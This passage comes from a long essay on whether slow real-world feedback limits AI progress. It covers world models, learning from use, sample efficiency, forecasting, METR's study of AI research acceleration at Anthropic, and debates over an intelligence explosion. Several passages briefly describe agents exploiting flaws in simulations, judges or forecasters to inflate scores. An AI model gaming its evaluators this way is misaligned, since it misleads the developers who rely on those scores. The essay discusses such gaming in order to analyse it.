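The effort required is still considerable. Trained staff produced about 90% of the benchmark's tasks. They learned the software, prepared realistic files and wrote the scoring programs, and two other people then completed each task to test it. The team also asked a language model for ideas, but the tasks it suggested tended to have unrealistic files, unrelated operations strung together and loopholes in the scoring. Dwarkesh expects AI to build accurate copies itself once it gets better at coding, and he thinks computer use may soon be solved as a result.

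Ding and Wang propose changing real services instead. They consider an agent that has to find suppliers, compare them, ask about changes to a product, negotiate, pay and check the delivery. If each step works 90% of the time, the whole purchase succeeds only 53% of the time. Services with stable and accurate responses would make such tasks easier to complete and to learn from. But the agent still couldn't replay a negotiation with the same supplier, and a delivery would take as long as before.

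Developers can also train a *world model*, which predicts what will happen after each action, and let an agent practise inside its predictions. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how an agent called Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It never played the game during training, yet it did better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data. Waymo and Tesla also train their self-driving systems in learned simulations.

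Minecraft has fixed rules, so past play is a good guide to future play. A simulated market would have to predict how customers and rivals will react to a product that doesn't exist yet, which is Reed's objection to simulation. The simulation could still help rule out bad ideas before a company tries the rest. But over thousands of practice runs, an agent may learn to exploit the simulation's mistakes, much as models exploit the mistakes of a judge. The developer would have to keep checking the simulation against the real market, which would take real-world time.

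World models are also far from being able to simulate a company. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that planning with them is so far limited to fairly short, specific tasks.

### Learning from use

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, want AI to learn mainly from its own interaction with the world. According to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, they divide recent AI into three eras: simulation, which included the Go program AlphaGo; human data, which began with GPT-3; and experience, which began in 2024. They expect agents in this last era to learn over long stretches of activity, with rewards that come from the effects of their actions and depend less on people's advance judgements of what is good.

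Their first example of the new era is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It learned by interacting with a program that checks formal proofs quickly and reliably, and that allows endless attempts at the same problem. AlphaProof is therefore good evidence that AI can learn from experience on tasks it can repeat, but it provides little evidence about whether AI can learn from a company that takes five years to succeed or fail.

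A model could learn from slower work by keeping a record of it in its context, the material it can draw on while working. Dwarkesh describes the optimistic version of this idea. People often say a new employee needs six months to become useful, so perhaps a model could keep six months of work in its context and learn the job without changing its weights. Six months is roughly 1,000 hours of work, which at 2,000 words an hour is only about two million words. Video of the same work would take up far more space.

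Models have become much better at learning from short experience. The ARC-AGI-3 test puts agents in unfamiliar games and rates how efficiently they learn the rules. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with context-management features designed by OpenAI. Context management can therefore make a large difference. But the games respond to each move immediately, so they don't test whether a model can connect a decision with a result six months later.

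Dwarkesh doubts that training on short tasks will teach models to do this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him that a model may do worse when its context is much longer than those it trained on. Dwarkesh says he may be reading too much into the remark, but models forgot instructions in OSWorld 2.0, which gives some reason to share his doubt.

He would prefer models to update their weights from the work they do for customers. By his estimate, AI companies use 30–50% of their computing power to serve users, and they waste most of what models could learn from that work. A model that did the work of 100,000 employees would gain 100,000 years of experience in one year. It could encounter rare problems that no single employee would ever see, and every copy could benefit from what one copy learned.

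As Toner and Narayanan noted, learning from use can start only once a model is useful enough and customers will tolerate its mistakes. Customers would also have to share their data, and results that take five years would still take five years. But learning from use could greatly reduce the delay for work with quick results, such as customer support, where a company might see within days whether an answer solved the problem.

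### How much experience people need

All these methods would work better with a more sample-efficient learner. People and machines are often compared on driving because both do it on real roads. Transformer notes that Florida requires 50 supervised hours before a teenager can get a licence, while Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 6.7 million hours, or 130,000 times what Florida requires of a teenager.

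The comparison is unfair, partly because a teenager has already spent years learning how objects move and how people behave. If every waking hour of a 16-year-old's life counts as practice, that is about 93,000 hours, and Waymo's figure is only about 70 times as large. But Tesla owners have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software, which raises the ratio to about 3,600. That agrees with Dwarkesh's estimate of three to four orders of magnitude, which also counts the teenager's earlier life.

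None of these figures measures how much driving a system needed to become competent. Waymo's 200 million miles include those its cars drove after they could already drive well, and exclude billions of simulated miles. The model must also be small enough to run on the car's computer, and *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes this limit as a major reason self-driving systems need so much data.

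The same essay describes an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018) that tested how much existing knowledge helps people play a simple video game. The researchers changed the graphics so that players could no longer easily recognise objects such as ladders and enemies. The time people took to finish the game rose from less than two minutes to more than 20. This suggests that much of people's apparent fast learning in the original game came from knowledge they already had.

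The essay also argues that children learn from sight, sound and touch as well as words. Dwarkesh replies that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence with far less sensory data. He points out that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, while a model that has read much of the internet still needs many experts for each new skill. The second comparison is more useful here, because a model entering a new profession would also start with a broad education.

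Some systems already learn quickly in narrow settings. EfficientZero V2 averaged better-than-human scores on a set of Atari games after about two hours of play, by practising inside a learned model of each game and retraining on its past moves. It still struggled with games that required long exploration before any reward, and founding a company is more like those games than the ones it learned quickly.

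The neuroscience and AI researcher Steven Byrnes objected in the comments that imagined practice should count when comparing programs with people. A program that plays 100 real games and 40 million imagined ones has still needed 40 million games. His objection is fair if the question is whether the program learns as well as a brain does. But for the speed of AI progress, the real games matter more, because a company with enough chips can run the imagined ones quickly.

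The human brain shows that efficient learning is possible, and EfficientZero shows that computing power can replace a lot of real experience in some games. Neither shows that developers can soon do the same for law or management.

### A thousand people with cameras

Forethought's Davidson, who expects an intelligence explosion to produce a learner at least as efficient as a person, has estimated how quickly it could get experience of real jobs. He suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear cameras on their heads. In four months, they would produce

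1,000 people × 4/12 of a year = about 333 years of experience

Davidson rounds this to 300 years. For 1,000 occupations, the project would need a million people. Paying each of them $10,000 to take part would cost $10 billion, which is a lot but not impossible for the largest technology companies.

The recordings would cover rare events quite well, since an emergency that a worker faces once every ten years would appear about 33 times. They would cover slow projects much less well, because nobody would record for more than four months. Recording different people at every stage of a three-year drug trial would show what each stage involves, but it wouldn't connect a decision made in the first month with the trial's result. Old company records could supply some of those connections.

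Video also doesn't capture people's reasons. If a manager reads an angry email and decides not to answer, the video shows only that she closed it. She could explain her decision aloud, but this would slow her down, and experts can't always say why they did something. The recording also can't show what would have happened if she had answered.

The quality of the human work in recordings also limits what an AI can learn from them. An AI might find better choices than this manager's by comparing many managers, but to find new strategies it would need good judges, accurate simulations or its own experience. Davidson himself expects AI to take longer to learn skills that are specific to one role, because it would have to shadow the only person who does the job.

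### Would firms share their data?

Davidson is less sure that employers would allow the recordings. A company's methods may be its main advantage over its rivals, and it would lose that advantage if an AI company learned those methods and sold them to everyone. He notes that the most successful sales pitch for business AI today is a promise never to train on the customer's data.

He thinks a high enough price could change firms' minds. One firm's data might help AI create value across the whole economy, so an AI company could offer the firm more than it ever expected to earn in profit, perhaps paying in the AI company's shares. Some owners would refuse because they enjoyed running their business or hoped for a better offer.

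Davidson puts more weight on exclusive deals, in which the AI learns from a firm's data and uses it only for that firm. But these deals would divide the data. If the 1,000 people worked for 50 firms of equal size, each firm's AI would learn from 20 people and get about seven years of experience in four months. That might be plenty for an AI that learned as efficiently as a person. If the AI needed 300 years of experience, four months of pooled data would be enough, but one firm's 20 employees would have to record for 15 years.

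Exclusive deals therefore depend on the breakthrough in sample efficiency that Davidson expects from the intelligence explosion. Without it, firms' secrecy could cause a long delay. Employees might also refuse to train their replacements, and Davidson accepts that distrust, privacy law and slow management could delay some deals.

His strongest reply is that competition will make it hard for firms to resist AI once a rival can use it to do the same work much more cheaply. An AI company could also avoid negotiating with reluctant firms by buying one or hiring their former employees. Competitive pressure is weaker in a public hospital or a school, and Davidson limits his forecast to competitive industries. He guesses that AI would learn to do most work in those industries within a year of the explosion.

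That seems possible for common jobs done on a computer, if the new learning method works as he hopes. It is less convincing for work whose results take several years. The forecast is also about automating jobs, and an AI could do most of a company's work without being better than the company's best people at the hardest decisions.

### Forecasting: slow results that developers can replay

Forecasting shows how a developer can sometimes avoid the wait. Suppose the question is whether a central bank will raise interest rates by March. In March, everyone will know the answer. Researchers commonly grade such forecasts with the *Brier score*:

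Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. For an event that happened, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 30% scores 0.49.

A model whose knowledge ends in 2024 can forecast events from 2025 and be scored immediately, because the outcomes are already known. It can also attempt the same question thousands of times from the same starting point. This works because a forecast normally doesn't change the event. The method is harder to apply to business decisions, because they change what happens next and history records only the result of the decision somebody made.

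In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 110,000 questions, most of them synthetic. With seven of its forecasts combined, the model matched OpenAI's o1 in accuracy. It was also better calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. So a fairly small model learned a useful skill from real outcomes, without anyone grading its reasoning.

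It didn't show that such training can surpass the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. In October 2025, the superforecasters averaged 0.081 and the best AI scored 0.101, where lower scores are better. On the institute's trend line, AI would catch up around the end of 2026. Leading models have improved greatly since then, so the gap may already be smaller or gone.

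Old forecasting questions have limits as training material. The developer has to keep later news out of the model's training text and search results, or the model can recall or look up the answer. For questions that take ten years to resolve, the model's knowledge would have to stop ten years ago. A model also learns much less from a thousand questions about one election than from a thousand about unrelated events, because one surprise can decide most of the election questions.

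A good forecaster could still help AI learn other work. A developer might train one on old business plans and what became of the companies, then use it to score new plans in minutes. As with any trained judge, another model might learn to write plans that the forecaster scores too highly. The developer would have to start some of those companies to find out whether this had happened.

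## Is AI research checkable enough to speed itself up?

AI research is especially important in this dispute because success there could make up for missing feedback in other fields. If AIs can automate their own development using the scores that AI companies already have, they might invent a way to learn from only a few examples of a merger or a drug trial. Davidson's forecast depends on this step, even if he is right that data problems would be a constant handicap. But if important parts of AI research have no usable score, AIs may have to learn them as slowly as Reed expects them to learn management, which would delay the invention of such a method.

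### Which parts have a score

AI research is a mixture of jobs, and some are much easier to score than others.

| Part of the work | Available score | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Making training code faster | Running time | Little, if the results stay the same |
| Making answers cheaper | Cost per answer | Whether quality has slipped |
| Changing a model's design or training text | Prediction error on unseen text after a small run | Whether the gain holds in a full-sized run |
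| Building practice tasks | A model's improvement after training on them | Whether the improvement carries over to other work |
| Designing tests of AI ability | Experts' opinions | Whether the test measures anything important |
| Choosing what to study | Usually none until much later | Nearly everything |

Engineering is the easiest part of AI research to score, because an agent can change the code, run it and read off the result. *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Nathan Lambert, 2026) gives two examples of what can be measured, how many tokens a chip processes per second during training and how much each answer costs. Anthropic regularly tests how much new models can speed up training code. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Nobody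 outside the company has audited these figures.

Gains of this sort eventually run out. Lambert expects agents to get models running close to the chips' limits within a few years. If a company's training already uses 40% of its chips' theoretical capacity, even perfect code could make it only 2.5 times as fast. The 52-fold gain on Anthropic's test suggests that the test starts with code far below the limit, so it may not predict how much a model could speed up code that engineers have already tuned.

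Research on model design and training data also has a score, but a less reliable one. A researcher can train a small model with a new method and measure how well it predicts text it hasn't seen, but the company wants to know whether the method will help in a run thousands of times larger. Suppose 10% of ideas would help at full size, and 80% of those and 20% of the rest pass a small test. Of 1,000 ideas, 260 would pass, and only 80 of those (31%) would help. Thousands of AI researchers could run far more small tests than people do now, but the company would still have to decide which of the 260 to try in an expensive full-size run.

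Research taste, the ability to pick ideas that will work, matters most when experiments are expensive. Suppose two laboratories can each afford 100 large experiments. If 1% of the first laboratory's ideas work and 5% of the second's do, the first gets one success and the second gets five. The first would need to run 500 experiments to match the second. Extra computing power can therefore substitute for taste, but it costs money. AI companies could automate research with models that have mediocre taste if experiments were cheap enough, as small ones often are.

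### What agents can do so far

The evaluation group METR has started to test the parts of AI research that are hard to score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models on skills that matter for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an account by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Meanwhile, some of the models' other capabilities kept improving exponentially.

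The failure at designing tests matters more. AIs can search very effectively for ways to raise a score, but somebody has to choose a score worth raising. If only people can do that, they will have to keep inventing new measures as the old ones stop being informative, and the pace of research will depend partly on how fast they do so.

Results are more mixed in day-to-day work at OpenAI. The company's *Research acceleration* update estimates how often its agents complete research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the software that serves models to users.

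That last figure counts against any simple rule that AI is good at whatever a machine can check. Agents usually failed at writing serving software, even though it has some of the clearest measures in the field, such as speed and cost. Those tasks may have been harder, or the changes may have had to fit into a large existing system, which a speed measurement doesn't capture. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents succeeded at 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure. They still had trouble with research judgement and planning experiments, and people often had to correct work that looked finished.

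### Patel's change of mind

Early in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have guessed that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AIs to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He then expects automated research to produce AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

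Patel hasn't withdrawn his earlier complaints about how models learn. In a follow-up discussion, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that today's AIs are still worse than people at almost everything and that even the best can't do his video editor's job. But he now thinks AI can overcome these weaknesses by becoming very good at one narrow field, AI research. He imagines a year with as much progress as between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

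Mathematics changed Patel's mind. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His most dramatic example is the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which he says an OpenAI model solved in 88 hours. The reading list for The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* dates OpenAI's post on the problem to 8 September 2026. Patel's argument doesn't depend on that result, because he also points to hundreds of other proofs that OpenAI has published.

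He accepts that AI has done much better at well-defined problems, such as finding a counterexample, than at inventing theories. This is a serious limitation in mathematics, since mathematicians mainly want understanding. He argues that AI companies mainly want to know whether a new recipe makes training more efficient or the model smarter, and they can use one that works without understanding why. He adds that AI progress over the past 15 years needed little new theory.

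Patel's example is the transformer. Before its publication in 2017, many researchers had already seen that a technique called attention could help models handle long sequences and make training easier to run in parallel. Patel credits the AI researcher Sholto Douglas with arguing that somebody could have combined these ideas two years earlier. AI models seem well suited to this kind of discovery, because they can draw on the literature of many neighbouring fields and keep trying combinations without fatigue.

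Agents could find a breakthrough combination of known techniques by brute force if its advantage showed up in small experiments. The transformer's did, since it already beat an older design in the small runs that Epoch AI describes. Suppose a field has 30 known techniques and the breakthrough is the right set of four. Testing all 27,405 possible sets would cost about $2.7 million at $100 per experiment, which is trivial for a leading AI company, but over $27 billion at $1 million per experiment. A method that works only at large scale would therefore be much harder to find this way, and an AI would need either theory or good taste to find it.

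### How good are the measures?

Checking an answer also costs more in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof cheaply and with near certainty, while an idea in machine learning needs an experiment. Patel gives the example of a study he did with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, on whether better data or better model designs explained more of the progress in the first stage of training between 2019 and 2026. The question had a measurable answer, but getting it took between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000 of computing power. At the higher price, answering 10,000 such questions would cost $1 billion.

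Cindy Wu objected on X that Patel had skipped the hardest step. In her view, most of the work of building general AI is turning fuzzy goals into measures that a model can improve on without gaming them, and creating the data behind those measures. This is Reed's worry about Goodhart's law, applied to the lab's own research.

Patel replies that the field already has good measures. One is prediction error on unseen text, which the first stage of training directly tries to reduce. For general ability, he suggests measuring how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematics problems it solves, or whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. None of these measures depends on how the AI works, so researchers could keep using them after replacing the transformer. He also argues that real advances, such as the transformer,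 tend to improve many measures at once.

His last point answers part of Wu's objection well. A trick that exploits one test is unlikely to raise scores on unfamiliar games, open problems and unseen text all at once, so a company could check whether the scores rise together. But all of these tests give a clear result fairly soon, so a model could improve on every one while remaining poor at judging a five-year business plan, and the company wouldn't notice. The tests would be more useful for checking whether AIs had found a faster way to learn, because a faster learner should need less feedback in business too.

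The study with Han also found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs. The data improved mainly through more careful filtering and artificially generated text. Machine learning researchers can do this work without being experts in law or medicine, so automated researchers might be able to do it too. However, the study looked at public datasets for the first stage of training. The bankers and lawyers whom AI companies pay for examples and rubrics contribute mostly to later stages, and Patel's finding doesn't show that an AI researcher could replace them.

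### Choosing the question

*Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, makes the best-developed case that proving things is only part of research. Ord published it in August 2026, before Patel's essay, which quotes it. He accepts that AI is starting to automate proof, but sees very little evidence that it can ask important questions or open up new fields, as Descartes did when he unified geometry and arithmetic.

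Ord imagines a machine that could prove any true mathematical statement in a microsecond. More statements fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe, so if the machine worked through them one by one, the stars would burn out before it reached the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. An AI disproved the standard conjecture about this problem in May 2026, but people had already identified the problem as worth solving.

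Ord measures how much of a theorem's information is already in its question. If a theorem takes 300 bits to write down, the yes-or-no question behind it contains 299 of them, and the answer adds one. This illustrates how much information a good question carries, but it's a poor measure of effort, because finding that last bit can take mathematicians centuries.

His more practical point is that there are no good benchmarks for asking mathematical questions, and so no good verifiable reward for training the skill. Models might have picked it up from reading mathematics or learning to prove things, but he knows of little evidence either way. He also accepts that AI may acquire it very quickly. The scarcity of evidence is therefore more a reason to be uncertain than to expect a long delay.

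Patel replies that AI has produced major results without this skill. That is a strong reply for problems people have already posed, and AI research has plenty of those. The main one is how to get more ability from the same computing power, which will still be worth working on even after AIs have solved it many times. An automated laboratory could therefore make a lot of progress without Ord's kind of insight. It would still have to choose among the countless experiments that might help, and people currently make many of those choices. Each experiment also takes far longer than a microsecond.

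Even without benchmarks, a company could have experienced researchers rank proposed experiments and train a model on their rankings, as others have done with rankings of stories and medical answers. It could later compare the rankings with the experiments' results, which in AI research often arrive within days or weeks. This quick feedback makes research taste easier to teach than taste in corporate strategy. But it is still difficult, because results also depend on luck and on how well the experiment was carried out, and the most valuable ideas are rare.

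### Faster experiments with similar models

Lambert, who trains language models, agrees with much of what Patel expects but draws a different conclusion. He thinks models will be superhuman at engineering for large clusters of chips in a few years. He also finds it reasonable that within two or three years AI could automate research on model architecture and data selection for the current class of models. But he thinks this would make experiments far easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature".

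He suspects that people inside AI companies expect too much because they see how fast the engineering is improving. Until now, the best AI researchers have often been those who could build complicated systems to test their ideas at large scale. If agents take over that work, which has a clear score, the main limit will be coming up with good ideas, which doesn't have one.

Lambert also expects feedback to improve. AI companies spend heavily on practice environments for reinforcement learning and get a clear return, although he reports that many researchers consider a lot of these environments very poor. If poor environments already help, better ones should help more, and he thinks many of the faults can be fixed. This is a reason to expect continued progress in fields where people already know how to build environments.

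His forecast describes one way AI could be transformative for years without becoming superintelligent. The cost of using models would keep falling and companies would find more uses for them, but AI might still have no economically valuable superhuman abilities outside mathematics and coding. Patel would expect the same efficiency gains to make it possible to search for and find a better kind of learner. The two disagree mainly about whether cheap experimentation is enough to find one, and no past example settles it. People found the transformer by experimenting, but their experiments since then have not produced a learner as efficient as a person.

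### METR's study of Anthropic

Until late 2026, most evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research came from the companies' own accounts. METR then spent eleven weeks, from August to October, examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing its staff. It published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR concluded that since October 2025, Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speedup, and thought that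 Anthropic's use of AI in research had probably caused most of it.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. METR thinks other causes played a larger role in late 2025, and some of them may have been ordinary improvements in training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models. A new training method can speed up progress for a while without AI speeding up research.

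METR considered limits on data, algorithms, and computing power for training and experiments, and saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months. If a data shortage were about to stall one of the leading companies, its internal records would be a good place to look for signs. But METR says it isn't confident in its assessment, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Twelve months may also be too short for a company to reach the level at which human experts can no longer help.

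Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

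The figure of 1.9 also depends on how METR calculated it. Lorica notes that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists this among the limitations that METR acknowledged. A company that starts slowly and then catches up will appear to be accelerating, even if the field as a whole is progressing more steadily.

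Above all, the index consists mostly of tasks that are easy to check. METR said this might have led it to overestimate the acceleration, though it also saw signs that the index sometimes understates growth in real-world impact. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that AI is helping Anthropic's models improve faster at checkable tasks, but much weaker evidence that they are improving at the same rate at law, management or choosing research questions. Patel's argument requires improvement at checkable tasks to lead eventually to improvement at these other tasks, and a year of benchmark scores is too little to show whether it will.

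### How much the slow part matters

Suppose AI makes 80% of research work ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days would now take 8 days for the first part and 20 for the second, or 28 in all:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.8 ÷ 10 + 0.2) = 1 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 3.6

The work that AI can't help with took up 20% of the original project and now takes up more than two-thirds of the shortened one. Even if AI did the rest instantly, the project would still take 20 days instead of 100, so it could never go more than five times faster.

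| Share of work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share is 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

This calculation may explain a puzzle in METR's findings. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate for the tasks people had in mind, the company could be moving only about twice as fast, because making half of the work 12 times faster gives an overall speed-up of 1.8.

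The calculation assumes that every project needs the same mix of work as before. A debate about Anthropic's code shows how much this matters. Its engineers merged about eight times as much code as they did before AI, and Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that this plausibly makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. A commenter considered an extreme case in which half of the work is coding and no progress is possible without the other half. Even if coding took no time, researchers could only double their output, including useful code. So an eightfold rise in code means either that much of the new code is less valuable or the two kinds of work can partly replace each other. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

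Both explanations are probably partly true. Researchers now build tools and run tests they wouldn't have bothered with before, and these extras are worth less than the work they used to prioritise. But some of the extras replace scarce judgement. A researcher who would once have spent a week deciding which of ten designs to try can now have agents test all ten. The real limit is therefore looser than the one in the table for small experiments, but close to it for full-sized training runs, because nobody can try ten of those at once.

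Whether the slow part of research stays slow matters for superintelligence. If AIs gradually learn to plan experiments, the unassisted share might fall from 20% to 5%, which would nearly double the overall speed-up, from 3.6 to 6.9 times. If the share stays at 20%, the speed-up wouldn't keep growing, but research could still go several times faster than today and produce a great many advances over a decade.

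### Does the loop strengthen itself?

AI's help with research could also fade out instead of building up to an explosion. Suppose an AI advance makes research 10% faster, which leads to a second advance that adds 5%, a third that adds 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would level off at 20%.

The technologist and writer Ramez Naam thinks the feedback is too weak for an intelligence explosion to be imminent. The economics blogger Noah Smith summarises Naam's case from September 2026 in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* Naam argued that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process, and that diminishing returns would make each gain in AI ability produce a smaller increase in speed. Going faster would also take exponentially more computing power and money. He also saw no sign yet that progress had accelerated.

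METR's study has since weakened the last of these points, at least for one company and for tasks that are easy to check. The argument about diminishing returns remains. Smith also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that progress has accelerated but find that each further gain has required more research spending. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If a company accelerates progress by raising its budget, the acceleration can't continue once the budget stops rising, unless AI takes over the work the money was paying for.

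In a later post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks exaggerate progress because their creators need tasks a machine can grade. He instead uses OpenAI's records of real research work. At an 80% success rate, the length of task the agents could handle grew much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts predict.

A rough calculation from OpenAI's published success rates suggests why people can read the same evidence so differently. It assumes that tasks in OpenAI's two groups typically take three hours and six hours, and that the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall by a fixed amount each time task length doubles. On those assumptions, the length of task that agents complete half the time grew from about 55 minutes in March to about 2 hours 20 minutes in October, while the length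 they complete 80% of the time grew only from about 13 minutes to 17. The 80% result lies well outside the range of the data, so the exact figures mean little. But agents could have become much more likely to succeed at hard tasks while remaining unreliable on fairly short ones.

Which measure matters depends on how quickly someone can spot a failure. If a test shows within minutes that an agent's code doesn't run faster, a 50% success rate is very useful, because the agent can try again. If a person has to read the work for an hour to find a subtle mistake, the same success rate may save no time. Checkable research can therefore speed up well before agents are reliable, but agents will have to become much more reliable before companies can leave harder-to-check research to them.

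Experts who have followed the question for years still disagree, though less than one might expect. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave a chance of about 20% that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%.
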